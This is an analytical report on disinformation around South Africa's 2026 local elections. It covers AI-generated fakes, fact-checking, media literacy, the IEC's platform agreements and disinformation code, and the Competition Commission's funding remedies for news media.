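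### The local elections of November 2026

South Africans elected their local governments on 4 November 2026. Mzekandaba reports that before the vote, CABC researchers found AI-made videos, posts and party scorecards on Facebook, X and TikTok. Tom Gshlain of the CABC said that making anyone appear to say anything can now cost less than a mobile data bundle. He also cited a fake Nelson Mandela advising voters against the ANC, but did not say when it appeared.

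In August the ANC, one of the biggest parties, openly used AI to make a parody video, about a minute long, of the DA's Tania Campbell and the mayoral candidate Khathu Rasilingwane in what looked like a mayor's office. The DA objected, according to Kaiser's *DA slams ANC over parody of Tania Campbell and Ekurhuleni mayoral candidate* (2026). The ANC was also targeted, with a picture of Ramaphosa throwing money to people from a car window. Africa Check ran the picture through an AI-image detector, which gave a high chance that AI had made it, according to allAfrica's *Ignore AI-Generated Image of ANC Leader Ramaphosa 'Buying Votes'* (2026).

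Older methods were still easy to find. People shared genuine footage from Rustenburg as proof of rigging, when it showed officials with a sealed ballot box they were using for home visits (allAfrica, *Video of South African Electoral Commission Officials Transporting Ballots Is Not Evidence*, 2026). A graphic with more than 40,000 views on X put the ANC at 43% in Tshwane, when legitimate polls had it at 24% to 26%, as Africa Check explained in allAfrica's *Disregard Fake Poll Claiming South African Political Party ANC's Support Is At 43 Percent* (2026). Another fake graphic, made to look like the public broadcaster's, carried an invented quotation from the ANC's secretary general (allAfrica, *No, South African Politician Fikile Mbalula Didn't Say 'People Killed During Apartheid...'*, 2026). AI may have been used for either graphic, though both could have been made without it.

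The IEC's chair had predicted deceptions aimed at single wards. Africa Check's *Ignore Doctored Election Poster Naming 'Mpho Makaka' As EFF Candidate* (2026) describes a possible example, a poster for ward 22 in Mangaung with a badly stretched face and a name missing from the official candidate lists. But the post that spread the poster probably wasn't meant to mislead that ward's voters, since it mocked the EFF as a whole. It had more than 20,000 views.

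The IEC remained a target, as Tshikota (2026) warned shortly before the vote in *Misinformation, disinformation and the threat to electoral integrity*. The day after the vote, ITWeb's *IEC tool flags misinformation spread on socials* (2026) reported that people had posted videos of election staff without context and claimed that they showed something improper. Real411 had registered 34 complaints, which also covered hate speech, harassment and incitement. By ITWeb's percentages, 20 concerned X, eight TikTok, three Facebook and three WhatsApp. South Africans use WhatsApp widely, so the low number of complaints about it suggests that people seldom report private messages to Real411, not that those messages were unusually truthful.

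ITWeb doesn't report how many of the 34 complaints involved AI, so they can't be compared with the seven in 250 from 2024. The examples show that AI content was easy to find in 2026, but not whether its share had grown.

### Whether a ranking from 2024 still holds

AI propaganda is also used outside election campaigns. After Burkina Faso's 2022 coup, AI-made videos showed supposed Pan-Africanists urging citizens to support the junta of Captain Ibrahim Traoré. Allen and Nehring explain that the speakers were stock avatars from Synthesia, a commercial tool for making training and marketing videos. Mispronounced words and visual distortions revealed that they were artificial. The videos spread from Facebook to WhatsApp groups and then to X. An NGO at first linked them to Russia's Wagner group, but nobody has established a connection.

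This was astroturfing, because the avatars in the videos made it look as if Traoré had admirers abroad. The videos took little skill or money to make, which supports the worry about cheap tools. No one knows how many people they persuaded.

A more ambitious possibility is an AI swarm, in which many AI-run accounts coordinate and adapt their messages without a person directing each one. Schroeder and colleagues (October 2026) found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. In early 2025, Allen and Nehring had similarly concluded that no campaign had yet combined all of generative AI's supposed advantages. These findings favour Wasserman's ranking, though a swarm that worked well would be hard to detect.

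When Wasserman ranked the threats in February 2024, he was thinking of fake posts, bot accounts and deepfakes. A chatbot that argued with each voter individually would be a different danger, one that wouldn't depend on deceiving anyone about who is speaking.

A campaign would first have to get voters to talk to such a chatbot, and rival campaigns could do the same. The ranking still fairly describes what campaigns in South Africa have visibly done, including in 2026, but it can't show what they might do with newer tools.

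A change would be hard to detect with the existing studies. Gondwe's team got closest to private conversations but excluded one-to-one messages, where a persuasive chatbot would operate.

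## The responses Wasserman proposes, and their limits

Wasserman traces false information to distrust and social division, so he doesn't think finding and removing false posts can solve the problem. In his 2022 article for The Conversation, he wrote that effective solutions "have to extend beyond addressing only digital content". He pointed to organisations mapped in his 2022 report that combine several kinds of work. Africa Check and Dubawa, for instance, check claims and also teach people to check claims themselves. Others campaign for internet access, data protection or press freedom. Even voters who know how to verify a story need internet access and a free press to do so. The report called for protecting press freedom in particular, according to UCT News.

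His proposals for elections are more specific, but he made most of them with Markovitz in a Daily Maverick article of February 2024. They wanted journalists to test politicians' claims, the public broadcaster to stay independent, and the platforms to be vigilant and accountable. They also welcomed a fact-checking coalition, an initiative by newspaper and broadcast editors, and an agreement between the IEC and the platforms. CINIA does research, publishes, and joins coalitions of this kind.

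### Better reporting, and who pays for it

Wasserman and Markovitz wanted much more reporting that checks disputed claims, along with investigations of candidates' records and analysis of their manifestos. When a party claims vote theft and the IEC denies it, for example, a reporter can find out what was in the photographed ballot boxes and tell readers which side is right, instead of just printing both statements.

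Wasserman and his co-authors gave the South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC) a special responsibility because it broadcasts in all 11 official languages, while most private news is in English or Afrikaans. A correction printed in English may never reach someone who heard the rumour in Xitsonga. But the SABC can only fulfil this responsibility if listeners believe it is independent of the government. Wasserman and his co-authors were encouraged that in September 2023 the SABC's board had removed a member as head of its news committee for allegedly interfering in coverage. They still expected politicians to apply more pressure.

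These responses all require journalists, and South African newsrooms have been losing them. The biggest attempt to help is an inquiry by the country's competition regulator into search engines, social media and generative AI systems, according to the Competition Commission's *Publication of the Final Report and Decision* (2025). The final report came out in November 2025. The inquiry's main result was a package of 688 million rand ($40 million) from Google and YouTube for national, community and non-English-language media, as Reuters reported in *South African media get funding package from Google after antitrust probe* (2025).

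The package is smaller than it sounds. Markovitz (2025), in *Media and Digital Platforms Inquiry final report*, explains that Google will pay it over five years, or about 138 million rand a year. In its provisional report, the Commission had suggested 300 to 500 million rand a year. Google had already promised 114 million rand of the total, for small and community media, the year before.

Meta offered advertising credits, a media liaison office and some training. The Commission found that Meta's ranking of posts had cut traffic to publishers such as Daily Maverick by 80% since 2020, but it did not order Meta to change the ranking. Daily Maverick's *Competition Commission report on Big Tech and media offers scant hope* doubted that such modest terms would rebalance anything. Markovitz's reply is that most of the remedies took effect immediately, whereas years in court would have left newsrooms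 with nothing in the meantime. Donald Trump had also threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies. (Neither commentator is neutral. Daily Maverick is one of the affected publishers, and Markovitz's think tank belonged to an alliance that lobbied the inquiry.)

The two accounts also differ on enforcement. Daily Maverick quotes a Commission document stating that recommendations are not enforceable. Markovitz describes annual sworn statements from the platforms and says the Competition Tribunal can penalise those that persistently fail to comply. Both are probably right, because the Commission made recommendations to ministers and imposed remedies on companies.

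X did not cooperate with the negotiations, so the Commission imposed terms on it. X and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, appealed, but withdrew their appeals in November 2026 after the Commission softened the terms, according to *X talks its way out of tougher CompCom remedies* (Mawson, 2026). X will now support publishers for two years instead of three, mainly by training them to earn money on its platform. xAI has promised to teach them how to manage its access to their content, but only as a voluntary undertaking. The Commission was still defending the deal on 23 November, The Herald reported in *Competition Commission defends X media deal* (2026). But the Commission's inquiry had found four South African publishers that earned a combined $914.25 from X's revenue-sharing programme, so training publishers to use it better seems unlikely to pay for many reporters.

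### Fact-checking after Meta's change of course

Fact-checkers find a claim that is spreading, test it against evidence and publish the result. A correction should reduce harm if people see it before they act on the claim, but it often arrives too late. GPPi's *To Save Elections From Disinformation, Fact-Checking Is Only the First Response* (2023) notes that a false story may reach tens of thousands of people before anyone debunks it, and that debunking stories in local languages takes even longer. Donors often pay for fact-checking projects only a few months before a vote, so the checkers start late. The same claims also return at every election, according to allAfrica's *What Gets Fact-Checked?* (2026), and checkers have to investigate them again.

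One response is to spread accurate information before or alongside false claims. Before Kenya's 2022 election, a consortium called MAPEMA tracked false narratives on social media and used what it learned to plan its own messages. It sent these out through news outlets, local authorities and more than 3,000 people with small online followings. GPPi reports that the campaign reached over 27.9 million Kenyans, but that figure doesn't show how many of them changed their minds.

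The coalition that Wasserman and Markovitz welcomed in 2024 tackled the problem of reach differently. Africa Check led it, and the members included AFP Fact Check, Daily Maverick, the Mail & Guardian, the local newspaper group Caxton, a student radio station and the SABC. A fact-check by one member could appear in national news, local papers and radio bulletins. No one seems to have measured what the coalition achieved. The Institute for Security Studies found that fact-checkers and traditional media played a significant role in debunking false claims in that year's election. But at a conference on its study, representatives of the IEC and the government's communication service said that false information had flourished anyway.

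Google's News Initiative supported the coalition, which raises the question of whether platforms should pay for work that might embarrass them. The risk of a conflict of interest seems small when the coalition is checking a party's manifesto, but it would be larger if the same newsrooms wanted to investigate how Google ranks false stories. Fact-checkers have few other large funders, though, and the more immediate danger is that a platform may stop funding them.

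Under Meta's fact-checking programme, independent organisations check posts and Meta attaches warnings to those they find false, as Instagram did with the fake Eminem video. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States, and the Institute for Security Studies said that warnings based on Africa Check's work could disappear too. By September 2026 Meta wanted to test Community Notes, in which users write the corrections, in 16 South American countries. Its Oversight Board saw benefits for free expression but warned against abolishing independent fact-checks, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Aufsichtsgremium warnt vor der Abschaffung unabhängiger Faktenchecks* (2026). Meta doesn't appear to have announced a similar plan for Africa, so the programme seems to continue there, but African fact-checkers have no assurance that it will last.

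More money and speed wouldn't make fact-checking work for everyone. Some members of the WhatsApp groups that Gondwe studied rejected fact-checks outright. This reaction, which Wasserman's account of distrust predicts, is a good reason for him to treat fact-checking as only part of the answer.

### What media literacy changes

Media literacy training teaches people to ask who made a claim, what evidence supports it and who gains from it. If the training works, a family member will stop a false message before it reaches another group, which no fact-checker can do in a private chat.

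The best African evidence on media literacy is mixed. Capacity4dev's study of South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal used questionnaires and focus groups with university media students, who should be more media-literate than most voters. Students further into their degrees were more likely to read an article, verify it and think about why they wanted to share it before passing it on. But year of study had only some effect on whether they believed false claims, and around 40% of the male students thought the photographs of the moon landing were fake.

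Even careful students said they would forward a false election story if it concerned the safety of friends or family, or if it was funny. Wasserman and his colleagues had found the same two motives in their own focus groups several years earlier. Someone who shares a story as a joke already doubts it, so teaching that person to spot fakes won't necessarily stop the sharing. Teaching people what happens to a joke once it leaves the group might help more.

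The study compared students in different years and did not test a course, so it can't show that literacy teaching caused the greater care. Older students may be more cautious anyway, or the less careful ones may have dropped out. According to Afromedia Network's *Study shows how election disinformation exposed deep social faultlines*, the researchers say that literacy is useful but no "silver bullet", and they also want stronger trust in democratic institutions. They noticed that Senegalese students trusted their electoral body more and seemed less vulnerable to false claims. With only four countries, this is weak evidence, but it fits Wasserman's view that distrust comes first.

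### Agreements with the platforms

The IEC's 2024 agreement was with Google, Meta, TikTok and Media Monitoring Africa, a non-profit organisation now called Moxii Africa. In October 2026 the IEC signed a successor, which added Microsoft. SAnews' *IEC enters into partnership to counter disinformation* (2026) explains how the process should work. Someone reports a suspicious post to Real411, which Moxii Africa runs. Real411 assesses the complaint and makes a recommendation. The IEC can then issue a public correction, refer the case to the Electoral Court, or send it to the platform, which is expected to deal with it quickly.

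The platform decides what to do under its own policies, and it need not share confidential user data. The IEC therefore gets a faster route to the companies but no power to make them act. The agreement alone also can't fix weak moderation in African languages, because the platforms keep control of their moderation policies. X didn't sign, although most of the complaints Real411 had registered by the day after the vote were about X. Still, a voluntary agreement was available before the election, and the IEC's chief electoral officer, Sy Mamabolo, valued the direct access it gave. Compulsion can be slow and uncertain. When the Competition Commission imposed terms on X, the company appealed and then settled on softer terms a year later.

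The editors' 2024 initiative relied on publicity instead. The South African National Editors' Forum and Media Monitoring Africa ranked the risks that platforms pose to elections and pledged to publicly expose people who use social media to endanger journalists or the vote. Exposure can hurt politicians who care about their reputation, but it has less effect on people who post anonymously.

South Africa has since added binding rules for politicians, which Wasserman and Markovitz had not proposed in their article. In September 2026 the IEC published a code requiring parties and candidates to check information before sharing it, label AI-generated content, and correct falsehoods within 36 hours of learning of them, according to ITWeb's *IEC gazettes code to tackle election disinformation* (2026). The Electoral Court can punish breaches. The code also covers anyone paid to post for a party, so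 it could apply to paid influencers like those of 2024 if someone can prove the payment.

The code applies only until the results are declared, as Polity's *The Electoral Code of Conduct on Countering Disinformation* (2026) notes. This cutoff is awkward because a losing party has most reason to claim fraud after the declaration. The code also does not cover an ordinary supporter who invents a story without a party's involvement.

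The published results are mostly counts of reports. Moxii Africa's *Electoral stakeholders target online disinformation ahead of local government elections* reports that Real411 received 184 complaints in the month from 31 July, 60% of them about elections. Two days after the vote, Stellenbosch researcher Kira Alberts put the total at about 700 reported items of election content, according to Moxii Africa's *IEC emerges as major disinformation target as vote counting continues*. That total is far above the 34 complaints reported the day before, so the two figures must cover different periods or sources. Neither source gives the number of posts that platforms removed or the time removal took, which would better test the agreement.

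### CINIA's coalitions

CINIA held its first summit at Stellenbosch on 23 and 24 July 2025. *First-of-its-kind summit hosted by SU's Centre for Information Integrity in Africa* (Roodt, 2025) lists more than 40 participants, including representatives of Meta, the IEC, Media Monitoring Africa, the editors' forum and the communications department. They discussed AI, cyber security, regulation, digital literacy and online abuse, and looked for research gaps and chances to collaborate. Wasserman said there that he wanted to "join forces" with a wide range of groups. Roodt reports no commitments by Meta or anyone else.

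Wasserman reported in the newsletter from CINIA (2026) that the centre had joined two networks for the local elections that year. The Partnership on Information Integrity in Elections works to counter disinformation, promote media literacy and voter education, and support journalism. The Local Elections Media Observatory monitors the elections and analyses risks. CINIA also planned monthly articles with Daily Maverick about disinformation and the electoral process, the first of which was written by the journalist Janet Heard. In a separate article in August, *Elections and the information integrity crisis*, Heard (2026) discussed a policy brief from the South African Human Rights Commission. She highlighted its calls for accountable platforms and support for independent media, which closely match Wasserman's own.

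Wasserman has also studied whether such coalitions work. *How civil society coalition-building affects information integrity during elections* (Madrid-Morales, Wasserman and Davies-Laubscher, 2026) draws on 36 interviews in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa, and finds promise in broad coalitions that, for example, connect fact-checkers with community media and grassroots groups. A rumour in a village can then reach someone able to check it, and a radio station that people there already listen to can broadcast the answer. The coalitions were short of resources, and the researchers want them to continue working between elections.

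The interviewees were fact-checkers, regulators, journalists and members of civil society groups, many of whom have a stake in such coalitions. They can describe how a coalition operated, but not whether it left voters better informed. IMS (2025), an organisation that supports independent media, is more sceptical, warning that political or business interests can capture coalitions and that short funding cycles don't suit long campaigns. It quotes Haron Mwangi, a former head of Kenya's media council, who thinks most such collaborations "lack the vision to effect lasting societal change". Madrid-Morales and colleagues call for work between elections, which would address the objection about time but would still need funding.

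Meta's presence at the summit raises a milder version of the problem with Google's money. Researchers need to talk to the company because it controls the data and how posts are ranked, but Meta could get credit for attending while changing nothing. CommBox's *Tackling Disinformation, Information Manipulation and Interference in Four African Elections* says the platforms have done little to curb false election content in Africa and calls for them to be more transparent.

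### Remedies aimed at AI

Few of these measures are specific to AI. Wasserman and Markovitz welcomed one that is, a voluntary pact that the heads of the major platforms made in Munich in February 2024 to make it harder for deepfakes to disrupt elections. The IEC's labelling rule is another, and is stronger because it carries penalties. TikTok has added an AI literacy hub to its app in South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya (Whitehead, 2026, *TikTok Launches In-App AI Literacy Hub in South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya*). South Africa would need the rest of Wasserman's programme even if generative AI did not exist, because Bell Pottinger and the vote-rigging rumours did their damage without it.

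Labels work best when the people making AI content aren't trying to deceive anyone. A party loses nothing by labelling an obvious AI parody, but someone who clones a candidate's voice the night before a vote will leave the label off. If voters get used to seeing labels, the unlabelled recording may even seem more genuine.

The older remedies probably matter more than the new ones against this kind of fake audio. If listeners can't tell a cloned voice from a real one, they need a reporter with time to find out where the recording came from and whether the candidate was there. They also need a broadcaster that can report the answer in their language before the polls open.
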